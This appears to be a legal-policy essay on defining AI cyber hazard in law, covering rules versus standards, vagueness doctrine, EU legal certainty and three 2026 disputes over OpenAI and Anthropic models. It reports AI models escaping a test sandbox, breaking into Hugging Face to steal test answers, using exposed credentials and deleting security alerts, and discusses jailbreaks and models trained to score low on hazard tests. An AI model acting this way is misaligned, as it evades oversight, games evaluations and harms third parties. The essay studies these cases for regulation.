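Suppose that missing a dangerous model costs $1 billion and that relying on the test raises the chance of a miss by 0.1 percentage points. Then $e$ is $1 million, the net saving per model is only $0.2 million, and the rule needs 30 models to break even. If the chance rises by 0.2 percentage points, $e$ exceeds $s+u$ and the rule can't break even however many models it covers. But $e$ could also be negative, because officials make mistakes too and developers can lobby them. Either way, when there are few models and the possible losses are this large, the accuracy of the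 test matters far more than the cost of writing it.

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws, since a rule can be complex and a judge can apply a standard crudely. People who complain that hacking tests miss too much are often objecting to simple tests, and a drafter can partly address this by adding more tasks and more realistic ranges. But added tasks can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

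### Transparency, accessibility and congruence

In 1983 the legal scholar Colin Diver proposed three tests of a legal text. The text is *transparent* if its words have the same clear meaning for everyone who has to use them. It is *accessible* if people can apply it to real situations without too much difficulty. It is *congruent* if it produces the behavior the lawmaker wanted.

Diver's example was deciding when an airline pilot should stop flying. A rule that retires every pilot at 60 is transparent and accessible, but it grounds some healthy pilots and lets some unfit younger ones fly. A ban on pilots who pose an unreasonable risk of an accident fits its purpose very well, but people will disagree about whom it covers. A long table that combines experience, blood pressure and scores on medical tests could be clear and accurate but would be laborious to use.

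A computing-power threshold is a fixed number, like a retirement age, whereas "significant uplift" requires judgment, like "unreasonable risk". A definition that covers any model able to solve 40 of 50 listed hacking challenges, with stated tools and a stated computing budget, is transparent. It is accessible to anyone with the model, the equipment and competent staff, which may exclude a small auditor. It can still fail on congruence, the match between the models it covers and the models that are hazardous. If the 50 challenges are too easy, the definition will cover harmless models, and if they all involve breaking into servers, it will miss a model that is mainly good at tricking employees.

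A definition can also stop fitting its purpose over time, even if its wording stays clear. *Legal Considerations* describes how US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best, even though exporters could have applied the definition correctly throughout.

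Developers may also change their behavior in response to a test. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a company gaming a rule. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognized official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A developer benefits from a low score on a cyber hazard test, so it could train a model to do badly on the listed type of challenge while leaving most of its hacking ability intact. The definition would be as transparent as before, but the regulator's precise test result would understate what the model can do.

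A drafter can look for such failures by writing down how much risk the test is supposed to prevent, as some other industries do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. They consider such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but think that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide cases. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. In Diver's terms, they give up some congruence to get a definition that people can apply. Writing down the reasoning won't make a pass mark reliable if the risk estimate behind it is unreliable, but it lets other people find the weak step.

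### Fair notice and vagueness

US courts can strike down a law as unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it prohibits, or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it however they like. Courts are strictest about criminal penalties and laws that restrict speech, and more lenient with business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a licensing rule for shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court reasoned that economic regulation often has a narrower subject, and that businesses can be expected to look up the law before they act and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. This reasoning fits frontier AI developers well, so a definition of AI cyber hazard probably doesn't need a numerical threshold to survive a vagueness challenge.

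A legal definition needs to make clear what somebody has to prove. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a law is vague when nobody can tell what the relevant fact is, not merely when that fact is hard to establish. Engineers may need months to establish whether a model can find unknown flaws in hardened software, but they broadly know what they are looking for. If a law uses an undefined term like "cyber weapon", an official might know everything about a piece of code and still not know whether the law applies to it.

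In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had been applying those words to an imagined ordinary version of each crime instead of to what the defendant had done. The Court said it did not doubt that laws applying a phrase like "substantial risk" to real conduct are constitutional. By analogy, a definition that requires officials to assess a particular model on evidence about that model should be fairly safe, while one that requires them to imagine a typical model of its class, in the hands of a typical attacker, would be easier to challenge.

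A court can also cancel a penalty because a law is unclear, while leaving the law in force. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the US Environmental Protection Agency had fined the company $25,000 over how it processed a solvent contaminated with toxic chemicals. A federal appeals court accepted the agency's reading of its own regulation but cancelled the penalty, because the regulation had not given General Electric fair warning of that reading. A court could similarly accept a regulator's interpretation of "significant uplift" for future cases but cancel the penalty against the first developer to get it wrong.

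A published test weakens that defense because the developer could have run it. If the test is secret, the developer can still use the defense unless officials have privately told it what they expect. This isn't a pressing problem for the classified threshold under Executive Order 14409, since the scheme is voluntary, but it would become one if Congress attached penalties.

The criminal penalty in the FRONTIER Act is less vulnerable than the Act's vague definitions suggest, because it applies to willful violations of an order, and a developer that has received an order about its model knows what it has been told to do. The harder legal question is whether the official had good enough grounds to issue the order.

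### Reasons and equal treatment

*An Administrative Jurisprudence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, identifies five principles that the rule of law imposes on government agencies: authorization, notice, justification, coherence and procedural fairness. US courts enforce much of this by asking whether an agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". To pass this test, an agency has to consider the evidence and connect it to its choice. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, partly because the agency had not explained why it didn't require airbags alone.

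A number alone does not satisfy that requirement. If a regulator restricts a model for solving 41 challenges when the threshold is 40, the developer can ask why 40 indicates danger. The regulator may lose in court if it answers only that 40 seemed reasonable. A restriction with no numerical threshold may be upheld if the regulator carefully explains why several pieces of evidence point to danger. Courts also tolerate a good deal of scientific uncertainty. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, also from 1983, the Supreme Court upheld the nuclear regulator's assumption that permanently stored waste would release no radioactivity. It said courts should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

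Coherence includes treating like cases alike, and a rule makes that easier. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has generally favored precise rules. It urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to put its interpretations of certain registration duties into rules "to the maximum feasible extent", and it gave similar advice on immigration, parole, foreign workers and banking. Most of these agencies decided large numbers of similar cases, and no single official could keep them consistent from memory. But a regulator that sees five frontier models a year can compare the files and explain why it treated them differently.

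Because there are few developers, a restriction on one directly helps a few known rivals, which makes favoritism easier to suspect. Schuett and colleagues accept that broad principles can lead to bias or arbitrary decisions, while rules at least formally treat everyone the same. For a hacking test, even formal equality requires testers to put the same elicitation effort into every developer's model.

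US regulators now have less freedom to decide what an unclear term means. *The Self-Delegation False Alarm*, another Columbia Law Review article, notes that agencies often work under statutes full of vague standards. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over the phrase "small electric motor". The Department of Energy interpreted it to include motors of up to 3 horsepower, but manufacturers argued that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court upheld the department's definition because it was reasonable. Today a court would probably decide for itself which reading was better.

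A judge could end up deciding what "cyber weapon" means after hearing from experts on both sides. Congress can avoid this by expressly authorizing an agency to define the term and keep the definition up to date. The authorization needs some breadth, because an agency allowed only to adjust a computing threshold may be unable to switch to a test of hacking ability when computing power stops being a useful measure.

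### Legal certainty in the European Union

Under the EU's general principle of *legal certainty*, the Court of Justice requires rules to be clear, precise and predictable in their effects, so that people can know their obligations. It applies the principle more strictly when a rule has financial consequences, such as fines under the AI Act. It does not require every term to have a single obvious meaning, and it expects professionals to take legal advice. The phrase "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers is therefore not automatically too vague, but a fine based on those words alone would be easier to contest than one based on a published measure.

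The Court is stricter about secret rules. In 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped a passenger named Gottfried Heinrich because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The list of prohibited items was in an unpublished annex to an EU regulation. In 2009 the Court held that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals. A secret hacking threshold that was legally binding on developers would face a similar objection.

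The AI Act combines a numerical threshold with the European Commission's judgement. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark results, training data and number of users. Developers can work out for themselves whether a model exceeds the threshold, but below it they can't tell from the criteria whether a model qualifies and only get notice through the Commission's decision. The Commission may also amend the threshold and add benchmarks as technology changes, so the law does not depend on today's tests staying useful.

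### The argument for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues argue that governments should begin with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves. In the meantime, they want regulators and independent experts to supervise developers closely, and suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Some duties can already be specific, such as those on which information developers must report.

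Testing is one of the areas where Schuett and colleagues would keep requirements broad. In 2024 they considered model evaluation more art than science, with no established best practices. Elicitation is particularly hard to prescribe because the best methods vary between models and each developer knows its own models best. A detailed testing procedure could therefore become outdated quickly or miss abilities that the developer's own staff would have found. For now, they would keep even voluntary technical standards fairly abstract. They also think it is easier for a regulator to judge whether a developer's tests are adequate than to write better ones.

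The history of US nuclear regulation gives some support for broad principles over detailed rules. The government began with detailed rules, but these failed to prevent serious accidents such as Three Mile Island, and operators found them burdensome. From the 1990s the regulator moved towards broader principles. Schuett and colleagues point out that the early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did. AI regulators know less than the industry, so they seem even more likely to write the wrong rules.

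Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on seven stated assumptions, and they accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if some are false. One is that the risks are poorly understood. The risks of hacking are better understood than they were in 2024, now that models have broken out of hardened browsers and developers have documented criminal campaigns. Another assumption is that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Schuett and colleagues admit that this could support either approach, since a company with bad incentives may abuse its discretion under a principle or look for loopholes in a rule.

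A law can state a safety duty broadly to let developers experiment with safety measures. If it says "keep your model's weights secure", every developer knows that it has a duty and can choose how to meet it. This argument for broad wording is much weaker when the wording defines the hazard. If the law applies only to models with "significant" hacking ability, a developer may not know whether it has a duty at all.

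Making coverage depend on the company could reduce this problem. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends regulating large frontier developers as businesses, with less emphasis on particular models or uses, mainly because governments first need to learn how serious the risks are. California's SB 53 partly follows this approach, since its heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a response to an evidence dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may lock in policies that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people unprotected. SB 53's required disclosures are meant to supply evidence for later laws.

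Another option is to put the details in rules that officials can change. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends keeping most thresholds and evaluation metrics out of Acts of Parliament and delegating them to bodies with enough expertise and money. Delegated rules can still be slow to change. *Legal Considerations* notes that a US agency usually has to publish a proposed change, take public comments and respond to them, which can take from several months to several years. A White House review can add months. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause, but a regulator may still have to use an outdated test for a long time.

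The case for precise rules is strongest when the government wants to take a model off the market. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for "a rules-based approach to controlling AI deployment", with a fair and clearly defined procedure for prohibiting, restricting or pausing a model. Yet one of its grounds for action, that a model "poses substantial risks to public safety", is a standard rather than a precise rule, and it leaves much of the hazard definition to judgement.

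How much vagueness is tolerable in a definition depends on what the definition triggers. If a vague definition makes a developer test a harmless model and publish the results, the mistake uses up some staff time and computing power. If it leads an official to withdraw that model, users around the world may lose access before any court has decided what the definition means. It is reasonable to require much stronger proof for a withdrawal, either a score on a published test or other evidence that the developer can examine and challenge.

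## Three disputes of 2026 in which the definition was contested

Definitions of cyber hazard were publicly disputed three times in 2026. Critics accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its policy required, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems. A good test would have settled part of each dispute, but often not the part that mattered most to the people arguing.

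### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, the lower of the company's two cyber thresholds. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High. It applied the classification because it could not rule out that the model did.

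That doubt came from tests of three skills. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that the attackers needed to find advanced exploits, automate an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or stay hidden. It chose a test with a pass mark for each skill. Earlier models had missed at least one mark, but GPT-5.3-Codex reached all of them.

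GPT-5.3-Codex's margin over its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, varied widely between tests. The two models did equally well on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications that OpenAI used to measure consistency, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. If both made three attempts at each of 34 challenges, the gap is about three attempts in 102, which could easily be luck. The new model improved clearly on OpenAI's cyber range, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor completed 8. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

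The testing firm Irregular also ran GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage operation under realistic constraints. The model solved none of the challenges. This result did not contradict OpenAI's reasoning, because the company regards passing its own three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High. But if the framework had tied High to CyScenarioBench alone, the model would have fallen below the threshold.

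After OpenAI classified the model as High, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had released it without safeguards against misalignment, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. A misaligned model might deceive its developers, sabotage their research or hide what it can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required these safeguards, among other protections, when the company made heavy use of a High model in its own work. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, the group argued that OpenAI had also broken state law. The penalties could run into millions of dollars.

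OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every High model in internal use needed the safeguards. The company said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

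The complaint is fair because OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report for the model the rule might have covered. A court can also settle the meaning of an unclear rule in the first case that raises it, but unlike OpenAI, it has no stake in launching a product.

OpenAI's reading also depended on a finding about autonomy, but OpenAI conceded that it had neither robust evaluations nor a threshold for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs through a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

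Some evidence suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex did have long-range autonomy. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the cyber-range results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project noted that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This evidence doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in the framework's sense, but OpenAI had not said what would, so critics could not show that the company was wrong.

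OpenAI also treated doubt differently in the two findings. It classified the model as High because it could not rule High out, but concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy because the proxies had not demonstrated it. If it had applied the first approach to both, it would probably have had to apply the safeguards. A drafter who combines two conditions in one trigger therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof for each.

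California has not announced any action over the release. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The investigation and lawsuit it announced later in the year concern the July break-ins.

A named autonomy test with a pass mark would have settled whether GPT-5.3-Codex met the second condition, but not whether there was a second condition, which depends on how one reads a sentence. OpenAI could have prevented that half of the dispute by adding the word "both" to make the sentence unambiguous.

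### OpenAI's separate framework for legal duties

In February, OpenAI's critics assumed that California's SB 53 made the Preparedness Framework binding. That is harder to argue now that OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it identifies as the document SB 53 requires. OpenAI says this framework is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework covers OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Nolan's news coverage also changed, from referring to commitments that were now legally binding in February to calling the Preparedness Framework voluntary in July.

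The legal framework has no equivalent of the disputed sentence. None of its tiers makes High cyber capability a trigger for misalignment safeguards, with or without autonomy. In the framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safety measures and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The framework has tiers for *loss of control*, which covers models that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down. A Tier 2 model does complex, sustained work about as well as an expert human and can reliably evade several methods of detection. But OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, and says they may change substantially.

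A critic repeating the February complaint under this framework would have to show that OpenAI's measures were not "appropriate", which is much harder than showing that a listed safeguard was missing.

There is an innocent explanation for OpenAI's two frameworks, although the arrangement could suggest that the company moved its specific promises out of reach of the law. OpenAI also had to satisfy the European code of practice, and the two frameworks define catastrophe differently. A company may reasonably want one document for regulators and another in which its researchers can try out ideas. The legal framework also adds some duties, such as publishing the reasons for any material change within 30 days.

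Whatever OpenAI's motives were, a law that holds companies to their own written commitments gives them an incentive to write vaguely, because they can be caught breaking a precise promise, while a vague one carries little risk. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called SB 53's requirements a low floor, because a company can adopt almost any plan as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. A legislature that wants measurable thresholds in these frameworks will probably have to require them and specify which parts a company may not replace with words like "appropriate".

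### The order of 12 June

In the second dispute, the US government had no published definition to apply. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to that model and to Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

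The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the government most likely used an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets the Commerce Department require one company to obtain an export license immediately, without public consultation. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

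It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible, but thinks a ban on all foreign access would need the further justification that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous uses.

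The two sides disagreed about that. Both accepted that somebody had found a *jailbreak*, a way to make a model give help that its safeguards are supposed to block. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated it. That partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

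Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor software flaws. It said the government had known about those flaws before Fable 5 came out, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

Engineers from both sides could have checked much of this by giving Fable 5, with the jailbreak, and GPT-5.5 the same software to examine, then comparing the number and severity of the flaws each model found. If the results had matched, the government could not have justified singling out Fable 5 by claiming that it gave attackers something new. If Fable 5 had found serious flaws that GPT-5.5 missed, Anthropic's main defense would have failed. Sacks's phrase "cyber weapon" is much harder to check, for the same reasons that make it a poor term in the FRONTIER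 Act.

Even if Fable 5 had matched GPT-5.5 exactly, the legal consequence would have been unclear. Anthropic saw the comparison as a reason not to restrict Fable 5, but an official could just as logically have used it as a reason to restrict both models. The definition therefore has to specify which baseline counts. California's SB 53 excludes risks from information that people can already get from sources other than AI models, so the comparison with GPT-5.5 would not have helped Anthropic under that law. This baseline seems safer. If a law counted only the ability a model adds to what other models already offer, each release would raise the baseline for the next, and the whole industry could become much more dangerous without any one model exceeding the legal threshold.

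A capability test would also not have addressed the main disagreement, which was about Fable 5's safeguards. Testers usually measure hacking ability with refusals reduced, but the government was worried about what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. A developer could therefore agree with the government on every capability score and still disagree about whether the product was safe to sell.

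The existence of a jailbreak is a poor standard, because skilled testers often find one. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK's AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, in about ten hours of manual work. The jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 tries per request. Testers in another campaign spent 1,375 hours and found six complete universal jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that these did not need to block the release, partly because it had other layers of protection. If the rule in June was that a model with a known jailbreak must come off the market, that rule would have ruled out releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

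A workable standard would have to measure how much a jailbreak helps an attacker and how much effort it takes. Some of this data already exists. OpenAI reported in September that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator could set a pass mark for such a test, although attackers would keep inventing methods it did not cover.

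The government had no such standard in June. The executive order that set up classified testing was ten days old, and the White House did not finalize the testing framework until August. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, contrasts the American approach with the European Union's. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, but it acts under published powers, while nobody outside the US government could see the American criteria.

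Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that officials should be able to block a model if outside assessors found that it posed unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, a pressing concern because Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to call it a supply-chain risk. When the order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. His reaction doesn't show that the order was political, but the government had published no test result that could rebut the suspicion.

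Both sides signaled that they wanted a quick settlement. After a meeting at the G7 summit in France, President Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and RUSI mentions reports that the White House and the company were working on a framework for judging the severity of flaws in AI models. A shared scale was still unfinished on 1 September, when OpenAI said it was working with other companies to define a common rating system for jailbreaks. Anthropic released newer versions of both withdrawn models in November, but this does not show which account of the original jailbreak was right.

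### The July break-ins and the Critical threshold

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the AI hosting company. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype had been taking a hacking test in an isolated environment, with their refusals reduced so that OpenAI could measure their full ability. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

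OpenAI also found in the investigation that its models had used publicly exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services during the incident, and had accessed a few more accounts in other tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that models were escaping their test environments, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. OpenAI missed these signs or failed to act on them.

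Several safety experts argued that the models had reached Critical, the higher of OpenAI's cyber thresholds, which would have triggered the company's commitment to halt further development. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes Johnston as saying that "a plain reading" of the framework pointed to Critical. Calvin thought so too. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

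Johnston also identified the best argument against his reading. The first route to Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and nobody outside the investigation could tell whether the July exploits qualified. A skeptic might read this as requiring the most severe kind, such as an exploit that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. The same route requires success against "many" critical systems, and it is hard to count one company's servers and a few user accounts as "many".

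The second route, a novel attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal, looks much closer to what happened. OpenAI had told the models to solve test problems, and the models chose the target and the method themselves. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed advanced models can exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems". The main open question is whether the target was "hardened". Hugging Face's security team caught the intrusion, but the framework has no standard for deciding whether defenses like theirs qualify.

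OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. On 7 August, it said it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September, it said Astra, which had no part in the break-ins, was the first model it was designating as Critical. The word "first" implies that OpenAI had not classed the research prototype as Critical. Yet it had begun treating Astra as possibly Critical in August because it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have ruled this out for the prototype, which had broken into a real company. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the incident, so outsiders cannot easily test it.

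The critics got some of the pause they wanted. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It attributed the slowdown to the break-ins and the early evidence about Astra. Because OpenAI never conceded that the July models were Critical, it could decide for itself which work to stop and when to restart.

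A numerical test could have settled the classification. Suppose Critical meant producing working exploits for previously unknown flaws in at least five of eight named products, within a fixed computing budget. OpenAI could have run the prototype on that test and published the count, which would have ended the argument over "many" and "all severity levels". But if a definition counted only formal test results, OpenAI would have had to ignore the break-in when classifying the model, even though it was better evidence of real hacking ability than most tests.

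The incident also showed that a model skilled at hacking may be able to steal a test's answers. The models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a cyber test, and any score they earned with stolen answers would have been weak evidence that they could solve the problems. A test-based definition needs testers who examine how the model reached each answer, and a rule for what to do when it cheats.

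Signs of this behavior had already appeared in February. In one cyber-range exercise, GPT-5.3-Codex set off security alerts that should have prevented it from finishing. It found a key in a log, used the key to get into the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI called this realistic but unintended, and repaired the exercise. After the repair, the model kept trying similar tricks without success.

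These episodes raise the question of whether a model will attack something without being asked to, which no capability test can answer. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test with decoy targets to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when their assigned task was very hard. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried. Astra is the more hazardous model by OpenAI's cyber thresholds, but on this test Sol was more likely to cause another incident like July's. One simulated environment can't establish how either model would behave elsewhere, but the result suggests that a definition based only on capability could rank models in the wrong order for this kind of harm.

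Another dispute concerned whether OpenAI should have known what its model could do. The company had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026), an article from the research group Epoch AI, responds that benchmarks and expert assessments had already led the group to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. If Barry is right, the existing tests gave adequate warning, and a better definition would have helped only if it had forced OpenAI to act on them.

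The February argument about autonomy also returned. Johnston pointed out that OpenAI had excused itself from the misalignment safeguards because GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days. "So where are the safeguards now," he asked. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher". Comparing a new model with a named older one is a simple way to set a threshold, since it avoids words like "substantial" and testers can run both models on the same tasks. The threshold still needs a rule for a model that outperforms Sol on only some tasks.

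California's response did not depend on the Critical threshold. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for evidence at the end of September. In the meantime, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The company may have learned from the incident, or it may have wanted to help write the next law rather than have one imposed on it.

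Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), the state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

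Public nuisance is an old and flexible legal standard, which broadly covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's safety or rights. The state can argue public nuisance without proving that a model reached Critical or scored above any threshold. It does need to persuade a court about what OpenAI knew, because it alleges in its complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous. Test results are likely to matter a great deal here. High scores from before July would help the state, while OpenAI could use low scores to support Pachocki's account that it had underestimated the model.

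## Writing the test and setting the pass mark

Suppose a legislature enacts that a model is hazardous if it "can solve at least 50% of a set of 50 professional-level hacking tasks". Two honest testers could apply this wording to the same model and reach opposite findings, because only one let the model search the internet, or because one counted a crashed task as a failure and the other excluded it. To prevent this, the law or its regulations have to specify seven things: the tasks and what they represent, the tools and access the model gets, whether its safeguards are on, its computing budget, the number of attempts, what counts as success, and how a score leads to a finding.

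Drafters can borrow from existing guidance. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, introduced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science on behalf of nine countries and the European Union, mostly advises outside testers to record and justify their choices. That suits research, where readers can judge the choices for themselves, but a law has to specify the choices because two testers with perfect records can still disagree.

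### From a threat model to a set of tasks

The tasks should come from a *threat model*, a description of who might attack what, and how. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little or no knowledge of security, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The attacker looks for software flaws and uses them to attack critical national infrastructure, such as a water supply.

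They then rank attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced nation state. A model gives uplift if it raises an attacker to the level of a higher tier, a definition that does not use the word "significant". The tier above the technical non-expert is the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. Testers can therefore investigate by experiment whether a data analyst with the model can do what an apprentice does without it.

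Attacking a real water company would be illegal, so the testers need proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The flaw-finding tasks range from locating a known flaw from a short description to discovering complex new ones that existing tools miss. To set the pass mark, the testers would ideally ask people from both tiers to try the tasks with only an internet search to help. If data analysts solved 8 of 50 tasks and apprentices solved 25, the pass mark would be 25, or 50%. These figures are invented, but a regulator with real ones could explain to a court why it chose that mark.

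Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument can fail. Testers under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly on, and paid volunteers may not try as hard as real criminals. Some attack methods are secret for national security reasons, so a developer may not know to test for them. Outside experts can check the choice of tasks, and government agencies can help with the secret methods.

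A legislature should be careful about copying the template, because the template is designed to show that a model is safe. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest attacks that could do unacceptable harm, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But a model that solves the easy tasks may be no help against a well-defended target, so a law that restricts models also needs tasks hard enough to show that the danger is real.

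Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a way to score a model on tasks of different difficulty. The testers sort the tasks into difficulty levels, run each task several times, and plot the success rate at each level. The curve usually starts near 100% and falls towards zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

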